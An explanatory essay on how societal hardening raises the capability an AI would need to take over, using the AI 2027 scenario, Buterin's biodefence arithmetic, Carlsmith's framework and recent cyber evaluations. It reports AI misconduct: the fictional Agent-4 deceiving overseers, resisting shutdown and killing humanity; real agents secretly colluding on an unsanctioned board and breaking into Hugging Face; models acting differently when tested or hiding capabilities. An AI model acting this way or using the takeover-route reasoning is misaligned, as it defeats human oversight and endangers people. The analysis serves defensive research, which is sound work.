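# Societal hardening and the capability an AI would need to take over

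## The argument and its background

In research on AI risk, societal hardening means changing the world outside the AI laboratory so that an AI system would find it harder to seize control. Examples include secure software, sensors that detect new viruses early, and manual switches that let power station staff shut the plant down. One argument for hardening is that it gives people more time to prevent an attack by an AI with bad goals. The AI would have to become more capable before it could succeed against a hardened society, and that takes time. Writers on AI safety have made parts of this argument for years, often in passing, but few have modelled it.

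### A scenario and its vocabulary

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues (2025), contains examples of most of the terms used in this argument. It describes month by month how AI might outgrow human control. The team chose 2027 because it was their most likely year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The scenario has two endings, and in the "race" ending nearly everyone dies.

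A fictional company, OpenBrain, trains a system called Agent-4. The training mostly rewards success at hard tasks, and OpenBrain can check honesty only within a narrow range, so Agent-4 becomes good at succeeding and at looking honest. It has a mix of drives to continue AI research, gain influence and avoid shutdown, and almost no concern for what people prefer. Agent-4 is a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject.

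In the story, the first AI that can do all the intellectual work of the best human AI researchers arrives in August 2027. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, follows in December. The period from AI that matches human AI researchers to superintelligence is called takeoff. It lasts about four months in the story, close to the border between a fast takeoff (weeks or a few months at most) and a moderate one (anything longer, up to several years). The scenario's authors thought it plausible that the AI progress it describes for 2027 would happen up to five times slower or faster.

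People get a warning in October 2027, when a whistleblower leaks a memo about Agent-4's misalignment. A joint company and government committee votes 6–4 to keep using the system, with a Chinese rival two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, which serves Agent-4's goals and becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials. American and Chinese AIs later make a deal against humanity's interests, and a joint successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray, after which drones kill the survivors.

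A takeover happens when an AI system, or several acting together, gains irreversible control over humanity. In this story, the takeover comes well before the killing. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future, some two and a half years before the weapons are used. By 2029 Consensus-1 also has what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. It runs a worldwide robot economy, and everyone knows that people would lose a fight. How large a lead must be always depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today.

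### Four premises

The takeover threshold is the lowest capability at which an AI's best available takeover plan succeeds with a stated probability, given the state of the world. A route is a way to attempt takeover, such as a cyberattack, an engineered disease or political influence. The argument has four premises.

1. Whether a takeover can succeed depends on the world as well as on the AI. The same system might defeat one society and fail against a better-defended one. If so, a threshold exists and can move, and the question is where it lies today.
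2. Hardening raises the capability needed. Two questions test this premise: whether a defence on one route raises the threshold when other routes stay open, and whether the spread of AI through the economy lowers the threshold faster than hardening raises it.
3. AI takes time to climb from the old threshold to the new one. If capability grew at a steady rate, the time gained would equal the rise in the threshold divided by that rate, so AI progress at twice the speed would halve what the same defences buy. The test is how long the climb lasts under a fast or a moderate takeoff.
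4. People can use that time to prevent the takeover. They need a warning they can act on, and the period between the first such warning and the moment an AI crosses the threshold is the response window. The test is whether governments and companies would do anything useful in it.

The fourth premise fails in the race ending of *AI 2027*. By October 2027 people have been warned and have about two months left, but the committee votes to continue. More time would have helped only if it had changed committee members' votes.

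### Buterin's case against the race ending

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made the best-known recent statement of premise 1 in July 2025, in *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025). He objected to the race ending of the AI 2027 scenario, in which the leading AI acquires almost unlimited power while everybody else's defences stay roughly where they were. The scenario also includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029, and he argued that a civilisation with that sort of medicine would not be helpless against a virus. He set aside whether superhuman AI would come as soon as the scenario predicts (he expected it later) and whether it would be dangerous by default.

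Buterin listed defences already in development. Filtered air and germicidal ultraviolet light might cut airborne transmission fourfold. Passive tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, so they stay home, might cut it threefold, and a modest boost to immunity in the airways might cut it by a further factor of 1.5. These factors multiply to 18, and Buterin put the total at perhaps 10 to 20. He thought this would be enough to stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, including measles. An attacker would need a pathogen that spreads more easily than any of those, and would need to get it past sensors that detect unfamiliar genetic sequences in the environment.

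The arithmetic is rough, and it treats the layers as independent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) calls the same idea defence in depth and gives the example of vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which works perfectly but which together reduce infection a good deal. Unlike a natural virus, an intelligent attacker would look for a weakness that several layers share.

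Buterin's conclusion extended beyond biology. He wrote that whether the leading AI can easily eliminate everyone else "is a knob whose position is very much up for debate", and that people can take action to turn it. He gave three preconditions. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security and must not all be controlled by the leading AI. The leading AI must be unable to hack every country's defences at once. It must also not control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to build defences. He called both his own arguments and *AI 2027* speculative.

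The preconditions matter more than the air filters. Filters and sensors protect against the killing in 2030, but by then people in the story have been without control for more than two years, so a society could survive the plague and still have lost control. To prevent the takeover as well as the massacre, hardening would have to work against the political capture of 2027 and 2028. Buterin is least specific about this part. He proposes a more fragmented information system, and AI assistants that are loyal to their individual users and help them resist persuasion.

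Premise 1 has drawn little opposition. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, observed that how skilled an AI must be at biological attack to be dangerous depends on how good the world is at biological defence. A reader of the LessWrong copy of Sotala's post suggested that reducing civilisation's vulnerabilities in general might also help where AI is the trigger. *AI 2027* also assumes the premise. In its scenario, Agent-5 could plausibly launch an open coup in December 2027, but holds off because people could probably still shut it down.

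The dispute is about who would do the hardening. Replying to Buterin, Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepted that careful preparation could foil any particular strategy, including bioweapons, if a rival company with an aligned superintelligence did the preparing. He expected no such rival because power would be too concentrated by then, and he thought a defender six months behind would probably lose. In the same discussion, the researcher Abram Demski added that AI would itself produce the defensive technology. If the best AIs had all joined one coalition, they could fail to produce the defenses that stood in their way, or produce poor versions of them.

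Tom Davidson, also in that thread, was more hopeful. He argued that an attacker also needs years to build physical infrastructure, so a six-month lag might be tolerable. He added that OpenBrain's staff could ask both an early model and human experts for their fifty best ideas for defence, then treat a glaring omission by the model as evidence of misalignment. Kokotajlo doubted that enough people would ever agree on what an omission meant, and Davidson conceded that OpenBrain probably would not make the effort. The exchange settles little, because both men are guessing how an invented company would behave, but it shows that premise 2 depends on when the hardening happens. Demski's objection does not apply to defences built before the leading AIs are both superhuman and misaligned. Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that longer timelines leave more time to build them.

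### Adapting to a capability instead of restricting it

Hardening society against AI takeover is a special case of adaptation to AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides responses to AI risk into two kinds. Capability-modifying interventions change which AI capabilities exist and who can get them, for instance by training a model to refuse dangerous requests or by limiting access to it. Adaptation leaves the capabilities and access to them unchanged and reduces the harm that follows. The paper compares this with climate policy, where mitigation cuts emissions and adaptation prepares for the warming that happens anyway.

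They trace harm along a chain: someone develops a capability, it diffuses, someone uses it dangerously, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Adaptation can intervene at three later points in the chain. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write personalised fraudulent emails to a company's staff. The company can make staff contact details hard to find, which makes the attempt harder (avoidance). It can train staff to spot such emails (defence). It can also keep false documents on its servers, so that whatever the criminal steals is worth less (remedy).

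Bernardi and his co-authors argued for adaptation mainly because AI gets harder to restrict as it gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Safeguards on models also fail, because some developers leave them out and users with access to a model's parameters can remove them cheaply.

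The argument about takeover uses this framework, but the fit is imperfect in three ways. Remedy drops out because a takeover is by definition something people cannot reverse, which leaves only avoidance and defence. Diffusion matters less because the dangerous system may be a single model that its developer has never released. Finally, Bernardi and colleagues hold capability fixed to ask how much harm it does, whereas the case for hardening depends on what happens as capability increases.

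Bernardi and colleagues also recommend that companies release models in stages, to give society longer to adapt. In the hardening argument, adaptation is itself a way to gain time. The two effects could reinforce each other, provided adaptation is quick enough. Their own example is discouraging, since society took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood.

Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" for a society's capacity to keep adapting. Others use it more broadly. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a proposal for measuring resilience to advanced AI, cites a definition of it as the ability to cope with external stresses and disturbances. In the broad sense, resilience is the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks, and hardening is the part that resists attack. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026), which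 extends the 2025 framework to AI agents, adds that resilience is always to a given threat. For example, a country can be well prepared for a pandemic but poorly defended against a cyberattack.

### Delaying a takeover and ruling one out

People who favour hardening often conflate two claims. The first is that hardening delays the point at which an AI could take over. The second is that enough hardening makes a takeover impossible, however capable the AI is.

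The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a clear version of the first in *AI for AI safety*, which describes a "sweet spot" in AI development where systems are capable enough to speed up safety work radically but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. Better countermeasures widen the sweet spot, and AI labour can help to build them, for instance by proving large amounts of software secure. In the terms used above, better countermeasures raise the threshold, and the extra time is worth having because of the work that AI systems below it can do. Carlsmith is not confident that the sweet spot will exist, or that people could stay in it for long.

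The second claim appears in proposals to base defences on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence could not get round. RAND researchers have developed this approach, and in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher (2026) hopes it could remove the threshold for a decisive strategic advantage altogether.

Buterin's position is somewhere between the two. He expects cybersecurity to strongly favour defenders in the long run, which would come close to ruling out cyberattacks as a route to takeover. He sets a lower standard for biological defences, arguing that an AI already in a powerful position might never try an attack that would probably fail at least in part. This deterrence depends on the AI having something to gain by waiting. Sotala described the opposite case, in which an AI strikes early despite a low chance of success because it expects a rival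 to move first and its own chances to get worse. Against a hardened society, such an attack would probably fail as a takeover but could still kill hundreds of millions of people.

The claim that hardening delays a takeover needs different support from the claim that it rules one out. Delay is useful only if all four premises hold. Ruling a takeover out requires the first premise and a much stronger form of the second, but the speed of takeoff and the conduct of governments hardly matter once the defences are in place. Evidence for delay therefore does little to support the stronger claim. For example, an eighteenfold cut in airborne transmission would make one route to takeover much harder, but a superintelligence might try another. Showing that a sufficiently capable AI eventually gets past every defence would refute the claim that hardening rules out a takeover, but not the claim that it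 delays one.

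## What the takeover threshold is and where it may lie today

Whether hardening delays a takeover or rules one out depends on how an AI's chance of success varies with its capability and with the society it faces. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith describes an AI's options as depending on both its capabilities and its environment. The local environment is the setting in which developers intend to train and run the AI, such as a laboratory's network, and the broader environment is the rest of the world. Better laboratory security improves the local environment by making it harder for an AI to copy itself onto outside computers. Societal hardening improves the broader environment, as does international coordination that helps governments contain an escaped AI.

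Carlsmith's idea of hardening includes cybersecurity, biosecurity and resistance to manipulation. It also includes "eating the free energy", by which he means filling the economy and public debate with benign, competent actors so that there are fewer easy gains left for a rogue AI. On this view, trustworthy AI systems are part of society's defences.

### A formal definition

Let C stand for an AI's capability and H for how well society has hardened itself. P(C, H) is the probability that the AI's best available takeover plan would succeed if the AI tried it. For a chosen probability p, the takeover threshold T is then:

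T(H, p) = the lowest C for which P(C, H) ≥ p

The best available plan is the best one that the AI could find and carry out itself, so a plan beyond its understanding does not count. Because P is the chance of success "if the AI tried it", it does not depend on the AI's motives. With H fixed, P cannot fall as C rises, because a more capable AI could always carry out a less capable AI's plan. People may guard a more capable AI more closely, but that is a change in its environment. If P stays below p however capable the AI becomes, there is no threshold for p, and people have ruled out a takeover with a chance of success of p or higher.

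The choice of p makes a large difference. Suppose, purely for illustration, that capability and hardening share one scale, that success is a coin toss when the two are equal, and that each further point of capability multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The thresholds would then be:

| Chosen probability p | Threshold when H = 10 | Threshold when H = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| 10% | 7.8 | 9.8 |
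| 50% | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| 90% | 12.2 | 14.2 |

With hardening at 10, an AI with a capability of 8 is below the threshold for someone who worries only once there is a 50% chance of takeover, but already well above it for someone who would not accept a 1% chance of permanently losing control.

On this curve, two points of hardening raise every threshold by two, but real defences may not raise them all equally. Suppose one further plan, which none of the defences affect, gave any AI at 5 or above a 3% chance of taking over. The 1% threshold would then stay at 5 however much was spent on the other defences, while the 50% threshold would rise as before. A single neglected weakness can therefore keep a low threshold from rising, and a government that wants to act before a takeover becomes likely has to watch a low threshold.

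### Copies, money and access

Capability is more than one quantity. An AI might beat every human at finding flaws in software and still be worse than a junior manager at running an organisation. What it can do also depends on how many copies of it are running, how much computing power and money it controls, and what its operators permit. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, lists ability and access separately in his definition of powerful AI. Such an AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It would also have every interface that a person working remotely has, including internet access, so it could order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions.

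These resources can substitute for intelligence. An AI that cannot find a new flaw in a bank's software might buy one from a criminal, set ten thousand copies of itself to search, or log in with a password that the bank gave it. The threshold is therefore the set of combinations of skills and resources that give an AI a particular chance of success. To express it as a single number, one has to fix every quantity but one. For example, one could ask how intelligent an AI must be to have a 10% chance of taking over if it starts with 10,000 copies, no money and no internet access. The answer would be lower if the AI started with internet access, even with the same model and the same societal defences. People who assume different starting resources can therefore disagree about how close an AI is to the threshold, even if they agree about how intelligent it is.

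Carlsmith counts tools and permissions as part of the local environment. Counting them with capability instead gives the same P and lets H stand for society's defences alone.

### Two test cases

Two million copies of an AI, each about as able as a skilled professional and running around the clock, would work as many hours as about 8.4 million people on a 40-hour week. In this scenario, the copies also have company passwords, payment accounts and authority to change the software that other firms rely on.

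People could understand any plan these copies made, and Carlsmith notes that restricting an AI's options is much easier if humans can at least recognise every dangerous strategy while it is under way. But people would still have to notice the plan, and two million copies take far more actions than people can review. The copies' main difficulty would be keeping the plan secret, since any one of them could expose it by refusing to join or by making a mistake.

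An incident in July 2026 suggests that the need for secrecy would hinder an AI takeover less than one might hope. AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, says that OpenAI did not notice the board for months. However, a takeover attempt would need far more agents to stay hidden while doing far more conspicuous things.

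The opposite case is a single superintelligence on a sealed machine that can only answer typed questions from three researchers. It would be far above a threshold based only on intelligence and far below one based only on resources. The definition avoids both mistakes if P covers the whole plan from the AI's starting position, including how it gains resources. The superintelligence would first have to persuade one of the researchers to help it or find a flaw in the machine, and its access to the world would then grow.

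Two such different systems can have the same chance of success. To use invented numbers, suppose the superintelligence has a 20% chance of getting out and, once out, an 80% chance of taking over, which makes 16% overall. Suppose the two million copies have a 40% chance of staying hidden for long enough and then a 40% chance of beating society's defences, which also makes 16%. Laboratory security that halved the chance of escape would lower the superintelligence's overall chance to 8% but would not affect the copies, which are already outside. Hardening acts mainly after an escape, and it probably works better against plans that a human could have thought of. If it cut the copies' chance of beating society's defences from 40% to 10%, and the escaped superintelligence's chance from 80% to 70%, the overall chances would be 4% for the copies and 14% for the superintelligence.

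AI companies sell access to many copies of systems with roughly human abilities, and customers connect those copies to their own software and accounts. Today's AI therefore looks much more like the two million copies than the sealed superintelligence, which favours hardening.

### Being able to take over and choosing to try

An AI might be able to take over without wanting to, or might try before it is able to. In Carlsmith's account, an AI goes rogue when it prefers its best rogue option to its best option for behaving well. The appeal of the rogue option depends on the odds of success, how much the AI wants the power it would gain (ambition), how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power (inhibition), and how much it dislikes what happens if it fails (failure aversion). The appeal of behaving well depends on what the AI expects to happen if it does, and how satisfied it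 would be with that outcome.

A simple expected-value version shows where the odds come in. Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at S, a failed attempt at F and continued good behaviour at N. It counts the use of means it dislikes as a cost D, and it puts its own chance of success at Q. It makes the attempt when

Q × S + (1 − Q) × F − D > N, or equivalently Q > (N + D − F) / (S − F)

If S is 100, N is 40, and F and D are both zero, the AI tries to take over once it thinks its chance of success is better than 40%. That figure would rise to 60% if good behaviour were worth 60 to the AI, if its distaste for the means were 20, or if it valued a failed attempt at −50. Carlsmith favours making good behaviour more rewarding, but is wary of making failure more painful for the AI, for both moral and prudential reasons.

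Hardening lowers Q, which also reduces the reward needed to make an AI behave. An AI that gives itself a 95% chance of success will behave only if good behaviour is worth more than 95% as much to it as a successful takeover, and people could hardly offer that much to an AI that wants unlimited resources. At a 20% chance, anything above 20% would be enough. Carlsmith is likewise most optimistic about rewards for weaker AIs, because a dominant one could take whatever people had to offer. Even defences that a superintelligence could probably beat may therefore reduce the risk by making an attempt less attractive.

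Q is the AI's own estimate, and it can differ from P. Defences the AI does not know about might defeat an attempt, but they would not discourage one. An AI might attack with almost no chance of success if it overrates itself, or if it expects its developers to replace it soon and so has little to gain from behaving well. The second case is similar to Sotala's example of an AI that strikes early because it fears a rival. An AI with a good chance of success might also wait for a better one.

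Failure aversion may be weak in systems made of many copies. Amodei described the agents in the Hugging Face incident as sacrificing themselves for the success of the group. If that is typical, the threat of shutdown would do little to deter an individual copy, and defenders would have to threaten the whole plan.

Some sceptics about AI takeover are making a claim about motives. The technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's continued existence. If he is right, few AIs would attempt a takeover, but P would not change. An AI could also value humanity's existence and still take control of humanity. Franzen also expects people to have comparably powerful AIs on their side, the point on which Kokotajlo and Buterin disagreed. This argument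 does concern P, because those AIs would count as part of H.

### How near current models are

Nobody can measure P by letting an AI try to take over, so Carlsmith suggests stress-testing the environment in pieces. If an escape would take five steps, a team of attackers can attempt each step separately, with safeguards so that success at one does not enable the next. This gives an estimate for a plan the testers have thought of, but an AI might find another. In practice, the public evidence consists of tests of particular skills, forecasts by people inside the companies, and reviewers' overall judgements.

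The clearest test results concern cyberattack. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

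By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the standard, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some answers in training, so the company assembled 20 newer flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. While working on those, Astra discovered two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

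These results show that an AI now has one of the skills a takeover might require, but the targets were pieces of software. To take over through cyberattack, an AI would also have to keep control while people disconnected machines, restored backups and looked for the culprit, and OpenAI's standard does not cover that. Whether a model meets the standard also depends on how good the defences are, since both versions refer to hardened targets. If software makers fixed enough flaws, the same model could drop below "Critical", and OpenAI has begun reporting Astra's two V8 discoveries to the software's maintainers.

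OpenAI also tested what its models would attempt. It planted tempting targets in a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, so that a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is older and less capable than Astra, pursued those targets in 56% of tests when it ran without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. A more capable model can therefore be less inclined to attack in tests, but this may not hold outside them. Bilge points out that AI systems can increasingly tell when people are testing them and may behave differently as a result.

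In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), a swarm as misaligned as the Hugging Face agents but more capable could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He thought this might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, with worse to follow if AI became more powerful without adequate safeguards. His warning was narrower than headlines suggested, as Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, reported on 12 September that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

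Damage on that scale would be terrible, but it comes to less than 1% of annual world output, and people could still recover from losing control of their computers. A botnet would still bring a takeover closer by giving the agents computing power, room for more copies and probably money, all of which reduce the intelligence they need for whatever they try next. Amodei bases his date on the accelerating pace of AI development. He sees models that outsiders do not, but he also has a stake in the policy debate, since he wants governments to require rival companies to make a commitment that Anthropic has already made. His view has become more urgent since June, when he wrote only that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind" the biological ones.

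The essay recommends slowing the growth of capability, which would delay crossing the threshold without moving it. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then a global effort. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about alignment from the models of the time. He argues that an extra year or two of alignment work now could greatly reduce the risk.

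METR is the best source for an outside judgement on whether current models could do catastrophic harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training.

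That explanation makes the review relevant to the threshold. Risk can be low because an AI could not succeed or because it would not try. If METR had relied on alignment training, its verdict would have been little evidence of what the models could do. A takeover is one kind of catastrophe, so a low risk of catastrophe implies a low risk of takeover. The review therefore suggests that P was small for Anthropic's models in the world of July 2026.

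The review does not estimate the distance to the threshold. Jurkovic and colleagues described their work as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

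One reason for doubt is that a model may be able to do more than it shows. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists the possibility that they do as a limitation. Bilge goes further and claims that tests can show that a capability exists but never that it is absent. This is too strong as a general rule, since repeated failure at a task that a model has every reason to complete is some evidence that the model can't do it. But it is a fair warning about a model that might gain by hiding what it can do.

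METR looked at Anthropic's models again in November, this time with access to extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. That threshold concerns AI's ability to speed up AI development. Crossing it would not change the takeover threshold, but later models could approach the takeover threshold faster. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of its report that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. In that case, the low risk found in July's models would be a poor guide to the risk from their successors.

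## How a defensive measure raises the threshold

Hardening raises the takeover threshold by lowering P, the chance that an AI's best plan would succeed. The AI must then be more capable to have the same chance as before.

How much more capable an AI must be to overcome a defensive measure depends on how steeply its odds of success rise with capability. On the earlier illustrative curve, where each point of capability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, a measure that halves the odds raises every threshold by about 0.7 points. If each point multiplied the odds by ten, the same measure would raise every threshold by only 0.3 points. A defence that stops most attacks by today's models may therefore hold back their successors only briefly.

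### Four ways to make an attempt harder

A measure can close a route altogether. If a power station has no connection to outside networks and its staff can run it by hand, an AI cannot shut it down remotely. Bernardi and colleagues describe this kind of measure as limiting an AI's access to key resources, or to the actuators it would use to act on the physical world. A closed route can reopen, for example if an engineer installs a modem to save a trip. Only a defence based on physical limits might hold against every attacker.

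Most defensive measures just make a step less likely to succeed. Suppose a plan has five steps and the AI has an 80% chance of succeeding at each, or about 33% overall. Cutting one step to 40% halves the overall chance to about 16%. Cutting all five to 70% does nearly as well (17%). But the gain can disappear if the AI can retry. At a step with a 40% chance, three independent tries give it a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

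Earlier detection can stop an AI from retrying after a failed attempt, because people who notice the attempt can change passwords, quarantine a city or switch off the machines involved. False alarms make this harder. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) describes tests of automated defenders on a simulated computer network, in which every defender scored significantly worse once the sensors had 1% rates of both false alarms and missed attacks. Responding to every alarm was among the best strategies when the sensors were perfect, but a defender trained on unreliable data beat it when they were not.

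Responding to an alarm also has drawbacks, even when the alarm is real. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes 134 trials on a practice network, in which the defender that best limited the damage from attacks also had the highest defence costs. If a country cut power to its own cities at every alarm, it would soon start ignoring them.

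The last way is to limit the damage so that people can recover. Nobody can remedy a completed takeover, but most plans would pass through stages that people can still reverse. Bernardi and colleagues give backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid as examples. If a plan needs a month-long blackout and engineers can restore power in two days, the AI also has to stop the engineers, which takes more capability.

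### The easiest route sets the threshold

An AI that can choose its route will choose the one it is most likely to succeed at. If Tᵢ is the lowest capability at which route i succeeds with the chosen probability, then for an AI that uses a single route:

T = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Suppose three routes need capabilities of 10, 14 and 40. These numbers are invented, and unlike the points on the earlier curve, they are on a scale where progress comes in doublings. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar scale to track hacking skill in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). It estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes human experts. This length has been doubling every few months.

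| Hardening | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Overall threshold | Rise in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 14 | 40 | 10 | – |
| Route 1 to 30 | 30 | 14 | 40 | 14 | about 0.5 |
| Route 2 to 40 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Routes 1 and 2 to 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| Every route by 40% | 14 | 19.6 | 56 | 14 | about 0.5 |

Tripling the capability required on route 1, from 10 to 30, raises the threshold only to 14, about half a doubling, because the AI switches to route 2. The rest of the increase on route 1 has no effect until somebody hardens route 2. Hardening route 2 alone doesn't raise the threshold either, because route 1 is still easier. Together, the two projects raise the threshold to 30, a gain of about 1.6 doublings (two if both routes reach 40). A government that judged each project separately could therefore easily reject both.

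The last row shows why measures that affect every route are attractive. Almost any takeover plan requires the AI to stay hidden for a while and to find computers to run on. A measure that made both harder, and so raised every requirement by 40%, would raise the threshold as much as tripling the requirement on route 1.

An AI that can use more than one route may need less capability than any single route requires. One reason is that only one of its attempts has to succeed. Three independent attempts with a 10% chance each give a 27% chance of at least one success, provided that a failure on one route doesn't alert people to the others. Progress on one route can also help with another. Money from cybercrime could pay for political influence, and political influence could keep investigators away from the cybercrime. A plan like that might work at a capability of 8 even if neither route works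 alone below 10. The lowest capability that any single route requires is therefore an upper limit on the threshold. But a combined plan depends on several things going right, so hardening either route would probably make the plan harder too.

### Buterin's calculation for airborne disease

Buterin estimated that cleaner air would cut disease transmission fourfold, immediate testing threefold and stronger immunity 1.5-fold, a rare attempt to quantify hardening against one route to takeover. These defences would lower a disease's basic reproduction number, R₀, which is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak dies out if this number stays below 1.

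Epidemiologists usually put R₀ for measles at 12 to 18. Dividing that by 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5) gives 0.7 to 1, so measles would just about stop spreading. But a tenfold cut, the bottom of Buterin's range, would leave R₀ at 1.2 to 1.8, and measles could still spread. His claim that these measures would stop even measles therefore holds only in the upper part of his range.

Multiplying the three factors assumes that each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone. A fourfold cut means preventing 75% of infections, and a threefold cut means preventing about 67%. Suppose cleaner air and testing both prevent infections in offices and schools but do little in homes. In the worst case, every infection that testing prevents is one that cleaner air would have prevented anyway. Together they would still give only a fourfold cut, and the total would be 6 instead of 18.

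The eighteenfold cut also depends on near-universal adoption. Suppose 90% of infections would have happened in places with all the measures, and 10% in places with none. The protected places would then contribute 0.9 ÷ 18 = 0.05 of the original transmission and the unprotected ones 0.1, so the overall cut would be less than sevenfold. Even a tenfold cut would require the measures to cover about 95% of transmission. Slow or uneven adoption therefore reduces the benefit disproportionately. Testing also works only if people who learn they are infected stay at home.

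Even if R₀ really fell eighteenfold, the rise in the takeover threshold would depend on how much more capable an AI must be to design a pathogen that spreads 18 times as easily, which Buterin doesn't estimate. The threshold on this route would barely rise if that took only slightly more skill, but the route would be almost unusable if biology made such a pathogen nearly impossible.

If the reproduction number falls but stays above 1, the disease still spreads, but more slowly. Cutting it from 3 to 1.5 would mean that new cases take about 23 rounds of infection to grow from 100 to a million, instead of about 8. People would have longer to notice and respond, which could be very valuable, but whether the attack fails would depend on what they do. An attacker might also use a related route. Buterin says his biological arguments do not cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built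 from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules), but he thinks neither could deliver a sudden, clean victory and that it is easier to see how people would defend against them.

### AI attackers on defended networks

Researchers can test a cyber defence by running the same AI against the same computer network with and without the defence. They use cyber ranges, which are simulated or purpose-built networks that an attacker can safely break into. They can't test air filters the same way, because that would mean releasing a pathogen twice.

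AISI's tests show how stronger security raises the capability an attacker needs, and how soon models can reach it. One AISI range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

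*Section 3*, an online summary of the outside tests on Mythos Preview, reports that the model could take over small networks with weak security but found no new way to break out of a properly configured, fully updated test environment.

AISI then built Zero Energy, a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, with a twelfth stopped by an unrelated fault, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. GPT-6.2 Astra ran with its cyber safeguards off and no security team watching, and a set-up error gave it a head start, according to Thesis9's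 *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

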